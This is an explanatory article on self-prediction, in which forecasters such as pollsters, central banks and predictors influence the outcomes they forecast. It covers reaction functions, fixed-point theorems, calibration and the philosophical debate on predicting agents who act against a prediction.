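# Self-prediction and the regress problem for agents that model their own influence on a population

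## A forecaster inside the population it forecasts

Self-prediction is forecasting by an agent that is part of what it forecasts, or can influence it. A central bank predicting inflation, unlike an astronomer predicting an eclipse, has to include itself in the calculation, because firms and households read its forecast before they set prices and wages, and because the bank will itself act on what it expects. Such a forecaster seems to need to predict the effect of its own forecast, then the effect of the corrected forecast, and so on without end. This is the regress problem, which economists have discussed since the 1920s. Logicians study a related problem in formal systems that reason about their own proofs, where the main result is Löb's theorem, and machine learning researchers study predictors whose outputs change the outcomes later used to score them.

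### A pollster whom voters believe

Suppose that a whole country trusts one pollster. From her interviews, she estimates that candidate A would have a 70% chance of beating candidate B if she published nothing. If she published 70%, some of A's supporters, who had thought the race was close, would stay at home, and A's chance would fall to 55%. She could anticipate this and publish 55% instead, but then fewer supporters would stay at home and A's chance would be 62.5%. If she corrected again and published 62.5%, the true chance would be 58.75%. Each correction accounts for the public's reaction to the previous figure but not to the new one.

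There is some evidence that voters respond like this. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, start from a standard model in which a person votes if P × B + D exceeds C, where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B the benefit of winning, D the sense of civic duty and C the cost of voting. A lopsided forecast pushes P towards zero. In a simulated election game, participants voted less as the published probability moved away from 50:50. They also cite a natural experiment in which turnout fell by 12 percentage points in French overseas territories that voted after the release of exit polls. Opinions differ on how far this applies to ordinary elections. A contributor to the blog discussion *about those claims that the election forecasts hurt the democrats in november* (2021) expected polls to feed back into voting in a primary with many similar candidates,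 but much less in a general election between two parties.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, described the difficulty in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928). In one of his examples, Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty and plans to take the train to Dover. Moriarty can work this out and wait for him there, so Holmes should get off at an intermediate station. Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover after all, and the reasoning never ends. Morgenstern drew pessimistic conclusions about economic forecasting from such cases. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, cite his book for the regress that first led people to think correct public prediction in the social sciences might be impossible. The pollster makes her corrections before she publishes, and she needs a single figure that would be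 right the first time. Grunberg and Modigliani warn against picturing the forecaster as issuing one wrong figure after another until she catches up with the public.

The problem can arise without the future affecting the past. Rennick (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, considers someone who hears that he will wear purple tomorrow and wears it for that reason. If the speaker chose "purple" arbitrarily, causation runs one way, from the prophecy to the clothes. It runs in a circle only if wearing purple is also among the causes of the prophecy, as it would be for an oracle who really saw the future. The pollster forecasts from a model of the voters, and the circle is in her reasoning, because the model has to include how her own figure will affect them.

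### When a probability is correct

One defeat for A does not refute a forecast that gave A a 60% chance of winning. The test requires many forecasts, and about 60 in 100 of the events to which a good forecaster assigns 60% should happen. Kalshi runs a prediction market, an exchange where people trade contracts on whether an event will occur. According to ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026), the company's own research found that events with a 60% chance on its market happened nearly 60% of the time.

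A probability of winning is also different from a share of the vote. If polls put A at 55% of the vote with a margin of error of one point, A is almost certain to win. With a margin of six points, A's chance is about 95%, on the usual assumption that polling errors follow a bell curve. In a survey experiment by Westwood and colleagues, roughly one person in ten mistook the chance of winning for the vote share.

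A forecaster with influence is correct only if the probability she states matches the event's probability after she publishes, not the probability it would have had if she had kept quiet.

### The reaction function

The reaction function f gives the probability f(p) that the event happens once the forecaster has made forecast p. The pollster's numbers above come from an invented rule, f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p, under which A's probability falls by half a point for every point the forecast rises.

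| Forecast for A (p) | A's chance after that forecast, f(p) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65% |
| 55% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 90% | 45% |

If the pollster publishes 60%, A's chance is 60%. A forecast with f(p) = p is called a self-confirming forecast, or a fixed point of f, because it is correct even after accounting for its own effect. A pollster who knows f can look for a fixed point directly and publish it once. The astronomer's prediction does not change the probability of the eclipse, so her f is flat and the problem does not come up.

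Making a self-fulfilling forecast raises the likelihood of the outcome it predicts, and making a self-defeating forecast lowers it. Both may occur in elections. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, describe a "bandwagon effect", in which voters shift towards the parties that lead in the polls, and an "underdog effect", in which they shift towards the parties that trail.

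Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, measured something close to a reaction function for the bandwagon case. They showed 234 people in the United States a randomly chosen level of public support, between 20% and 80%, for each of three policies, and asked them before and after how likely they would be to vote for each policy. Raising the figure from 20% to 80% raised support by about 8 points, or roughly one point for every seven-point increase in the figure. The effect was statistically significant for only one policy, free trade, on which many respondents had no firm view. The study is a rough guide to the effect of repeated election forecasts, because it tested policies rather than candidates and showed each person only one figure per policy.

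The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", gives the example of a solvent bank in 1932 that fails because its depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and queue to withdraw their savings (*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, 1948). He contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. He mentions the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Ludwig von Mises gives a clear example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people learn in May that a boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early.

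Merton's definition was narrower than the one above, since it required the prophecy to be false at the start. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, relaxes this to "false or arbitrary" and adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what happened, thinking their belief merely reflected the facts. Driving on the left in Britain therefore doesn't count, since drivers know that the convention holds only because everyone follows it. These conditions suit the sociology of error better than the regress problem, because a forecaster that fully understands its influence still has to allow for it.

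The direction of a forecast's effect doesn't determine whether the forecast is correct. Suppose an agency announces a 90% chance that a sound bank will fail, and the announcement raises the real chance from 2% to 50%. The forecast is self-fulfilling, but it is still 40 points too high. The pollster's 60% forecast is self-defeating because it lowers A's chance from 70%, but it is correct because the chance falls to exactly 60%.

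Self-defeating reactions cause the most trouble when the forecaster can publish only "yes" or "no". Vural (2011), in *When Models Interact with their Subjects*, simulated a population of 10,000 in which each person is in state A or state B. A scientist repeatedly samples 500 people and publishes which state the majority is in, and about 5% of the population notices and reacts. If those who notice join the published majority, everyone ends up in the same state and the report stays true. If they avoid it, the population keeps fluctuating around an even split, because a report of a slight majority for A is enough to produce one for B. The scientist in this model cannot publish "about half", which would have been close to the truth throughout.

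### Three routes of influence

Most of the literature considers forecasts that influence people by being announced, and such forecasts have become more common. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) described the November midterms as the first major US elections since prediction markets went mainstream, with live odds appearing throughout news coverage and social media. Experts feared that voters would trust the odds too much and suspect fraud where results differed. An accident in 2018 comes closer to a test of influence than these fears do. On election night the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of taking the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%,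 and that US government bond yields rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Traders could see the same partial counts, however, so the forecast may not have caused all of these changes.

A forecaster can also influence a population without announcing its forecast, by acting on it. In one of Biggs's examples, a teacher believes that a pupil has great ability, teaches the pupil better as a result, and so brings about the high marks she expected. To test for this effect, researchers pick pupils at random, persuade the teacher that they show special promise, and compare them with their classmates at the end of the year. The comparison gives information about the reaction function because it shows what would have happened if the teacher had believed something different. Economists often call an unannounced forecast "private" and treat it as having no effect, which is correct only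 if the forecaster doesn't act on it. To predict the pupil's mark, the teacher has to predict her own teaching, which depends on her prediction.

The remaining route requires neither an audience nor power over events. Suppose one driver among ten thousand must choose between a main road and a side road, and all the drivers have the same information and reason the same way. Nobody hears her forecast, and one car more or less makes no difference. But if she concludes that the main road will jam and takes the side road, so do the others, and the side road jams instead. She hasn't caused their choices, yet her forecast goes wrong unless it accounts for their making the same forecast. Here p stands for the forecast they all share. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, models groups in which each member is too small to matter and ignores his or her own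 effect. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as in a bank run, so the shared forecast tends to fulfil itself. "Hermits" do the opposite, as drivers do when they try to avoid a traffic jam, so the shared forecast tends to defeat itself.

### Three questions about the regress

Arguments about whether an agent can predict a world that contains it often merge three questions, and the answers can come apart.

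Whether a forecast can be correct after accounting for its own effect depends only on f. The pollster has a correct forecast at 60%. But if drivers avoid a road whenever the published chance of a jam is 50% or more, cutting the real chance to 10%, and crowd onto it whenever the published chance is lower, raising the real chance to 90%, no published figure can be correct. The regress then never ends, because each revised forecast changes the outcome again. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave conditions under which a correct public forecast must exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied the question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that unless the forecast rests on a very narrow class of data, a statistically correct one may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

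Knowing that a correct forecast exists is little help to a forecaster who does not know f. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would need to know every relation in the model, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and may therefore never learn the correct figure. Polling research illustrates the practical difficulty, since researchers disagree about whether general elections react at all strongly to forecasts. A forecaster that must also represent its own reasoning as part of the world it predicts faces further limits, and Löb's theorem bears on some of them.

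A forecaster that expects its forecast to cause harm may withhold it. In *Forecasting the Depression*, Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986) repeat a story that the economist James Tobin heard from W. L. Crum, a professor connected with the Harvard Economic Service, which sold business forecasts. Crum said that in the summer of 1929 an assistant noticed that the service's charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no cause for one in the state of business and feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential source would itself hurt the markets, so he suppressed it. Fair and colleagues found only mild support for the story in the service's data, but the motive is plausible.

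A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may still have to choose what to report, because f can have several fixed points. If a trusted agency gives Merton's bank a 2% chance of failing, depositors may stay calm, making the chance 2%, but if it publishes 95%, they may run, making the chance 95%. Both forecasts are correct, but the second leads to a worse outcome for depositors. The agency's choice depends on how it is rewarded, and the usual reward schemes for honest forecasting, known as proper scoring rules, rest on the assumption that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

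## How a forecast can allow for its own effect

Suppose an analyst forecasts whether a bill will pass, and undecided members of parliament like to be on the winning side. If she published a forecast of 0%, the bill would still have a 30% chance of passing, and each point she added to the forecast would add 0.4 points to that chance. A published forecast of p therefore gives the bill a real chance of f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. She could start with 0% and repeatedly correct her forecast to match the resulting chance. Publishing 30% would raise the chance to 42%, publishing 42% would raise it to 46.8%, and publishing 46.8% would raise it to 48.72%. Each correction is smaller than the last, and the figures approach 50% without reaching it.

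She can also solve for the fixed point directly, since p = 0.3 + 0.4p gives 0.6p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. The corrections add up to the same figure, because each is 0.4 times the one before, and 0.3 + 0.12 + 0.048 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. The regress in this case has infinitely many levels but a finite sum. (If the analyst's own reasoning helps to determine f, computing f is a further problem.)

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) calls a reaction of this kind "drift". The event has some probability if nobody forecasts it, and a forecast moves that probability a fixed fraction of the way towards the forecast. For the bill, the probability without a forecast is 50% and the fraction is 0.4. Unlike the pollster's undisturbed 70%, the undisturbed probability under drift is always a fixed point, so an analyst who forgot about her influence and published 50% would still be right.

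### How fast the corrections settle

The influence strength L measures how much the outcome can change per unit change in the forecast. It is the smallest number for which |f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L|p − q| for every pair of forecasts p and q. L is 0.4 for the bill and 0.5 for the pollster, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p.

If L is below 1, there is exactly one fixed point, p*, and repeated correction leads to it from any starting figure. A forecast p misses p* by |p − p*|. The corrected forecast f(p) misses it by |f(p) − p*|, which equals |f(p) − f(p*)| because p* = f(p*), and is therefore at most L|p − p*|. Each level of reasoning thus multiplies the error by at most L, and n levels multiply it by at most Lⁿ. There can't be a second fixed point q, because |q − p*| would equal |f(q) − f(p*)| and so be at most L|q − p*|, which is impossible for two different points when L is below 1. The full result, which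 also establishes that p* exists, is Banach's fixed-point theorem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, apply it to forecasts over any finite number of outcomes and describe a world with L below 1 as one that dampens the forecast's influence.

At L = 0.4, five levels of correction cut the error to about 1% of its original size. At L = 0.9, the same accuracy takes 44 levels. The direction of the public's reaction affects the path but not this bound. The analyst's figures climb towards 50% from below, while the pollster's alternate above and below 60%. A forecaster can bound her remaining error without knowing p*, because her distance from p* is at most |p − f(p)| / (1 − L). At 46.8%, the analyst's forecast differs from its result by 1.92 points. Dividing by 0.6 gives 3.2 points, which is exactly her remaining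 error.

Repeated corrections can fail to settle when L is 1 or more, even if a correct forecast exists. If f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is correct, but a forecaster who starts at 70% moves to 30%, then back to 70%, and so on forever. She can avoid this by correcting only part of the way. Moving halfway from 70% towards 30% takes her to 50%.

A value of L below 1 is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* also models "reversion", in which a confident forecast makes the result less predictable, for instance because the favourite's supporters don't bother to vote. Let u be the undisturbed probability and w = 4(p − 0.5)², which is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. Then f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)u. If u is 80%, publishing 80% lowers the chance to about 69%, and the correct forecast is about 73%. L is 1.2 because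 the public reacts sharply to forecasts near 0% or 100%. But f(p) lies between 50% and 80%, where the slope is never steeper than 0.72, so the corrections converge from the second step onwards.

### When a correct forecast must exist

A correct forecast exists whenever the reaction function f is continuous, which is a weaker condition than L < 1. Continuity means that the outcome probability doesn't jump when the forecast changes slightly. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) presents Herbert Simon's argument as a drawing. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting probability up the side, both from 0 to 1. The graph of f is an unbroken line from f(0) on the left edge to f(1) on the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the outcome probability equals the forecast.

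Let g(p) = f(p) − p, where f is continuous. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) = f(0) is at least 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 is at most 0. By the intermediate value theorem, g(p) = 0 for some p between 0 and 1, and at that p, f(p) = p. The same reasoning can be used to find a fixed point of a known f. If f(0.5) is below 0.5, there is a fixed point in the lower half of the range, and if it is above 0.5, there is one in the upper half. Halving the range ten times in this way locates a fixed point to within a thousandth, even if repeated correction would not have reached it.

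Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the existence result to forecasts with several parts, such as a probability for each of five candidates. Any continuous function that maps a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has a fixed point, and the possible probability forecasts for a finite list of outcomes form such a set.

Economists first applied the theorem to this problem in the 1950s. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) modelled a commodity market whose suppliers base their price expectations partly on a published forecast. They assumed that a forecaster could predict the price correctly in private by solving the model's equations. They also assumed that the price stays within bounds and depends continuously on the published figure. From these assumptions, they proved that at least one figure would come true if published.

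In a hypothetical wheat market, farmers plant more when they expect a higher price, and the larger harvest lowers the price. If they expect a price of e, the actual price will be 12 − 0.5e. Without a public forecast they expect 10, so the price will be 7. But a published forecast of 7 would be wrong, because farmers who believed it would plant less and the price would be 8.5. A correct public forecast P must equal the price that results when farmers believe it, so P = 12 − 0.5P, which gives P = 8.

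Simon's paper of the same year dealt with elections. He assumed that publishing a poll figure changes the vote through bandwagon and underdog effects, and that the vote varies continuously with the figure. He concluded that a pollster can in principle publish a figure that the vote will confirm. Both papers disputed the claim that social scientists cannot make correct predictions in public. Grunberg and Modigliani went further and concluded that the main difficulties in predicting social events are present even when the prediction is kept private. Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that neither paper gave a practical way to find the correct figure.

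### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Continuity guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, which readers consult when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. The three differ greatly under repeated correction, as two starting points show.

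| Corrections made | Starting from 50% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 88.0% |

The slope of f at each fixed point explains the pattern. Near a fixed point, each correction multiplies the error by roughly the slope there, which is 0.4 at 10%, 0.64 at 90% and 1.225 at 60%. Errors near 10% and 90% therefore shrink, while errors near 60% grow by more than a fifth with each correction. A forecaster who starts at exactly 60% stays there, but one who starts at 59% drifts down to 10%. Which correct forecast she reaches depends on where she starts and how she searches. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* makes the same point about AI forecasters.

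The 60% forecast is no less accurate than the other two. Few forecasts in this example are badly wrong, because the public's response brings the actual chance close to the forecast. Between 10% and 90%, the largest gap between a forecast and the resulting chance is 5.4 points, at a forecast of 30%. Readers could therefore learn little from the newspaper's accuracy record about whether it had calmed depositors or alarmed them.

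### A public that does the opposite

There may be no fixed point if the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly, as with the drivers who avoid a road once the forecast of a jam reaches 50%. Suppose an event has an 80% chance if the forecast is 50% or lower and a 20% chance if it is higher. Then every forecast up to 50% is at least 30 points too low, and every higher forecast is more than 30 points too high.

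A forecaster might try choosing at random between two neighbouring figures. If she announces 50% half the time and 51% the other half, the event follows 80% of the first announcements and 20% of the second. Overall, the event happens half the time, which is close to her average forecast of 50.5%. But each announcement is still about 30 points off, and anyone who kept separate records for the two figures would notice.

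Statisticians have studied randomised forecasting in their work on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes an argument by Oakes that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes, since the weather could always do the opposite of what the method predicts. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature and proves that a forecaster who randomises can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever Nature does.

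Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method. Suppose a weather forecaster gives the chance of rain in multiples of 10%. It has rained on three more of her "50%" days than predicted, and on six fewer of her "60%" days. She now announces 50% with probability two thirds and 60% with probability one third. Rain would worsen her record if she said 50% and improve it if she said 60%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With these probabilities, the expected gains and losses nearly cancel whether or not it rains, and a finer grid of forecasts makes the remainder smaller. The method requires no knowledge of the weather, which is why Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name than "forecasting".

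The method requires Nature to settle the outcome before the forecast is randomly drawn, though Nature may know the method and even the odds of each announcement. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that calibration becomes impossible again if Nature sees the drawn forecast before choosing the outcome. A public that reacts to a published forecast has seen the result of the draw, so Foster and Vohra's theorem doesn't help a forecaster with a contrarian public.

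A forecaster who publishes her figures can still meet a weaker standard, which Foster and Hart call continuous calibration. Under this standard, the record for each figure also includes days when the forecast was close to it, but gives them less weight. Forecasts of 50% and 51% are then judged largely together, and the event happens on about half of those days, as it should. The forecaster can therefore choose her figures by a fixed rule instead of at random, even if the public knows them in advance. The standard suits users whose decisions change gradually with the forecast, and is much less useful to someone who will act at 51% but not at 50%.

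Perdomo proves a related result for reactions of any shape, including those with jumps. His forecaster doesn't know the reaction function and learns only from the outcomes that follow her forecasts. She can still find a randomised forecasting rule that passes a large set of calibration tests, as long as the tests don't distinguish sharply between nearly equal forecasts. But he shows that such a rule can be calibrated yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. With the contrarian public, for example, the forecaster always says "about 50%" although the real chance is sometimes 80% and sometimes 20%.

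### Objections to the existence proofs

The 1954 proofs use continuous variables, but votes come in whole numbers, so the vote can't vary continuously with the published figure and, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply. This hardly matters in a large electorate. Among a million voters, one vote is a ten-thousandth of a percentage point, so a reaction that moves in steps of that size stays very close to a continuous one, and the fixed point of the continuous version is wrong by no more than the difference between them. Rounding the forecast to a whole percentage adds an error of at most 0.5 × (1 + L) points, or 0.7 points for the analyst's bill. The chance of winning can also vary smoothly even though the number of votes can't. The problem is more serious in a committee of five, where one member's change of mind can decide the result, or wherever many people switch at the same threshold.

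Another complaint about Simon's proof is that mathematics alone can't establish what is possible in society, and that experience had already shown that published election forecasts can come true. But the proof shows that an accurate forecast is possible if voters react continuously, and leaves whether they do to observation. Experience of past successes wouldn't tell a pollster whether her next forecast could succeed.

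Jordan's result, that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, is harder to set aside. It is consistent with Brouwer's theorem because his forecasts depend on data and have to be right whatever the data are. A standard kind of example from the economics of information shows how this can make a correct forecast impossible. In the example, the forecaster's data reveal whether the harvest abroad was good or bad. If everyone knew, the price at home would be 10 in both cases, because two effects of the foreign harvest would cancel. If only a few traders knew, the price would be 9 after a good harvest and 11 after a bad one. If the forecaster publishes different forecasts in the two cases, everyone learns about the harvest, so the price is 10 both times and at least one forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes the same forecast in both cases, only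 the few traders know, so the price is 9 or 11 and one figure can't match both. Even the slightest difference between the two forecasts reveals the harvest, so prices don't respond continuously to the forecasts, as Brouwer's theorem would require. Publication influences people here through what it reveals about the harvest as well as through the price it predicts, and the simple reaction function f(p) leaves out the first effect.

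Palacio-Vera objects that a forecaster may not know how far people will believe her. In the wheat market, suppose farmers only half believe the forecast and expect a price midway between the published figure and their own 10. The correct public forecast is then 7.6 instead of 8, and an economist who published 8, hoping to be fully believed, would see a price of 7.5. According to Palacio-Vera, K. W. Rothschild's (1964) extension of the 1954 model makes the difficulty look worse, because imperfect public forecasts in that model keep the price from ever reaching equilibrium.

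The outlook is better for some populations in his own model, where people revise their expectations after each round by a fraction α of their last error. If they are all hermits, like drivers avoiding a jam, and α is below 1, the population swings less and less until it settles. The resting point doesn't depend on the forecast, so a forecast of that point eventually comes true even if people only half believed it. If α is exactly 1, the swings never die down, as with f(p) = 1 − p above. Populations of trackers, like depositors in a bank run, have no such resting point, and the outcome depends crucially on the forecaster's credibility. Palacio-Vera imagines a forecaster who predicts that seven eighths of a group will cooperate, knowing that the real share will be half of whatever she announces. Her public forecast fails, although she can privately predict seven sixteenths and be right. He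 concludes that no correct public forecast is possible in such a case, but with his numbers a forecast of zero would have been correct, since half of zero is zero.

The hopeful answer also depends on repetition. Commuters can learn from their mistakes because they choose a route every day, whereas an election happens once. Palacio-Vera adds that the population must settle before its resting point moves. Perdomo offers another answer, a method that works without the forecaster knowing how far people believe her, but it too depends on many forecasts to a public that keeps reacting in the same way. The guaranteed limit on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so making that limit ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many observations.

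### Measuring the influence of election forecasts

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of L. The experiments by Westwood and colleagues are among the most direct attempts to measure how people react to published probabilities. In the first, 4,151 members of a US survey panel read about an invented Senate race. Those who read that the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Others read the same forecast expressed as an 87% chance of winning, and they expected a vote share of 64.6%, about eight points more.

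In the second experiment, the simulated election game, 1,171 participants played five rounds. In each round they belonged to one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote for their own. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. The researchers chose the published forecasts at random, so differences in voting can't reflect real differences between the races. A forecast 20 points away from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). Published vote shares had no detectable effect. In a follow-up, Westwood and colleagues varied the group size they told participants, from about 32 to 512 members. This should have changed the value of a single vote, but it made no difference. People seem to judge roughly whether the race is close rather than work out their chance of casting the deciding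 vote.

These figures are for turnout, which can fall a long way without changing who wins. Suppose 52% of an electorate prefers candidate A, 60% of each side would normally vote, and a forecast gives A a 70% chance of winning. If the 3.4-point drop affected only A's supporters, A's share of the votes cast would fall from 52% to 50.5%, which could easily change A's chance of winning. If it affected both sides equally, A's share would stay at 52% and the forecast would have no effect on the result. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that the leading and trailing teams reacted differently. They suspect that real forecasts discourage the leader's supporters more, partly because the effect on certainty in the survey experiment was larger when the respondent's own candidate was ahead.

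Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a field experiment in which phone calls reporting a close race raised turnout among the people who answered, while postcards with a similar message had no measurable effect in two studies. Later work points the other way. For *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues ran a website with regularly updated forecasts of the governor's races during the 2022 US midterms and followed 1,327 participants in 15 states for about five weeks. The forecasts slightly increased people's intention to vote. Both findings may be right, because intentions are weaker evidence than votes and the website showed the range of possible results graphically instead of giving only a single probability.

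Rothschild and Malhotra's experiment on policy support, which offers a rough idea of L, found that opinion moved by about one point for every seven points in the published figure. If the chance of winning an election responded equally weakly, L would be about 0.14, and two rounds of correction would remove about 98% of the error. That is a large assumption, because in a close race a small shift in votes can greatly change the chance of winning. On present evidence, a pollster also can't be sure whether to adjust her figure up or down, because the direction of the effect is uncertain.

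## How an agent can contain a model of itself

The proofs that a correct forecast exists take the reaction function f as given. For a central bank, f depends partly on the bank's own decisions, because inflation depends on the interest rates the bank will set after seeing its forecast. To work out f(p), the bank has to predict those decisions.

### Simulation and self-description

Suppose a program that both forecasts inflation and sets interest rates starts by simulating itself in full. The simulated program also starts by simulating itself, and so on, so none of them ever gets past this step. If a complete run took T steps, it would have to contain another complete run of T steps plus at least one more step, so T would be at least T + 1, which is impossible for any finite number. A faster computer doesn't help, because T counts steps, not seconds.

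A program can nevertheless contain a complete description of itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, and the same trick works in English:

> Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can make whoever follows it write out that same instruction. It contains the same words twice, once as an order and once as text to copy, so it doesn't need an endless nesting of copies.

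The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can also use its own description in any computation. For any computable rule g that takes a program's text and a further input y, his recursion theorem guarantees a program e whose output on y is g(e, y), as if e had been given its own source code. To construct e, let D(x) be the program that takes y and runs program x with the text of x as its first input and y as its second. Let v be a program that takes x and y and computes g(D(x), y), and let e be D(v). Given y, e runs v on the text of v and on y, which produces g(D(v), y). Since D(v) is e, this output is g(e, y).

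Once a program has a copy of its own code, it can reason about that code without running it. Suppose a navigation app has to forecast traffic on a side road where it may send cars. Its code shows that it never directs more than 500 cars an hour to any one road. If the side road has room for another 500 cars an hour, the app can conclude that its advice won't cause a jam there before it works out what today's advice will be. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no general method answers every question of this kind about every program, but many questions about particular programs are easy to answer.

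### A machine that defies its forecast

Some agents make a correct forecast impossible however well the forecaster understands them. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács describes a superintelligent predictor that must forecast whether a device will light a red or a blue bulb at noon. The predictor knows every law of physics and exactly how the device works, and has all the computing power it needs. At 11:59 it must register its forecast by pressing a red or a blue button. A simple circuit in the device detects which button was pressed and lights the bulb of the other color.

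Let P be the registered forecast and A the bulb that lights. Pressing blue lights the red bulb, and pressing red lights the blue one, so A = not-P. The forecast is correct only if A = P, which is impossible because it would require P = not-P.

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) suppose that a predictor in this position falls back on a default answer, say blue. Red will then light at noon. The predictor can know this in advance, but it can't press the red button without changing the result.

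The argument therefore rules out correctly predicting an agent that hears the prediction and reliably does the opposite. The predictor could still write "red" in a notebook that the circuit cannot detect, and be right. An outside observer who knows which button the predictor will press could do the same. The vaguer forecast that one of the two bulbs will light stays correct even if everyone hears it.

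### Predicting someone who doesn't want to be predicted

Philosophers took up these questions in the debate on determinism. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in classical physics no calculating machine could completely predict its own future, partly because it can't fully describe its own activity of describing. By Kleene's theorem, a machine can contain a full description of its own program, but a finite machine still can't, in general, store a full record of its changing memory inside that memory. Popper also argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a computer couldn't predict whether it would later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that if a predictor were built to return an error message to every mathematical question, that response would be easy to foresee.

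The neuroscientist Donald MacKay held, in papers from 1960 onwards, that a prediction of a person's choice has no truth value beforehand. As Rummens and Cuypers describe his view, a true prediction must be true whether or not the person hears or believes it. This test is stricter than requiring a prediction to be self-confirming. The pollster's forecast of 60% is correct once published, but it fails MacKay's test because A's chance would have been 70% if she had published nothing. Rummens and Cuypers find his notion of truth implausible, because future events depend on earlier ones, which can include a forecast.

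Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to extend the argument to predictions that nobody discloses. He imagined a person who cares more about escaping prediction than about which option he gets, and who has the same information as the predictor. If the information implied that this person would choose option a, he could work that out and choose b. So the information either implies something false or implies nothing about his choice. Scriven concluded that keeping the prediction secret would not help, because there is no sound prediction to keep secret.

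He thought that such a person could also defeat forecasts of probability. If the predictor concludes that the person will choose from the first half of a list r% of the time, the person can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This rule defeats every forecast except 50%, which it makes correct. To defeat every forecast, the person has to change his response abruptly at some point, as the drivers do when they abandon a road once the forecast of a jam reaches 50%.

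David Lewis and Jane Richardson's 1966 reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, identifies a hidden premise in Scriven's main argument. The predictor needs enough computing capacity to follow the other person's reasoning to the end, and that person, the "avoider", needs enough to duplicate the predictor's reasoning. Scriven assumed that both could have enough at once, which is impossible if each needs one more step than the other takes. If the predictor has 1,001 steps and the avoider has 1,000, the predictor finishes and the avoider can't find out which prediction to defy. If the numbers are reversed, the avoider escapes. For every predictor there may be an avoider who escapes it, but it doesn't follow that a single avoider could escape every predictor. An avoider with no limit on his calculations would escape every limited predictor, but against an equally unlimited one, both might calculate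 forever and he would never choose.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) shows how to construct an experiment that defeats any given predictor that always answers within a fixed number of steps. The experiment runs the predictor on the experiment's own description, which Kleene's recursion theorem supplies, and then produces the opposite of the predicted result. This takes longer than running the predictor alone, so a slower predictor that takes enough steps to simulate the whole experiment can get the result right. It may need only slightly more steps. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson notes that a program taking about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

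Rummens and Cuypers reply that computing power doesn't matter if the predictor must announce its answer at a fixed time before the act. The circuit with the bulbs calculates nothing and only reverses a signal. They are right about disclosed predictions, but Lewis and Richardson's reply still holds for a prediction that the agent has to work out himself.

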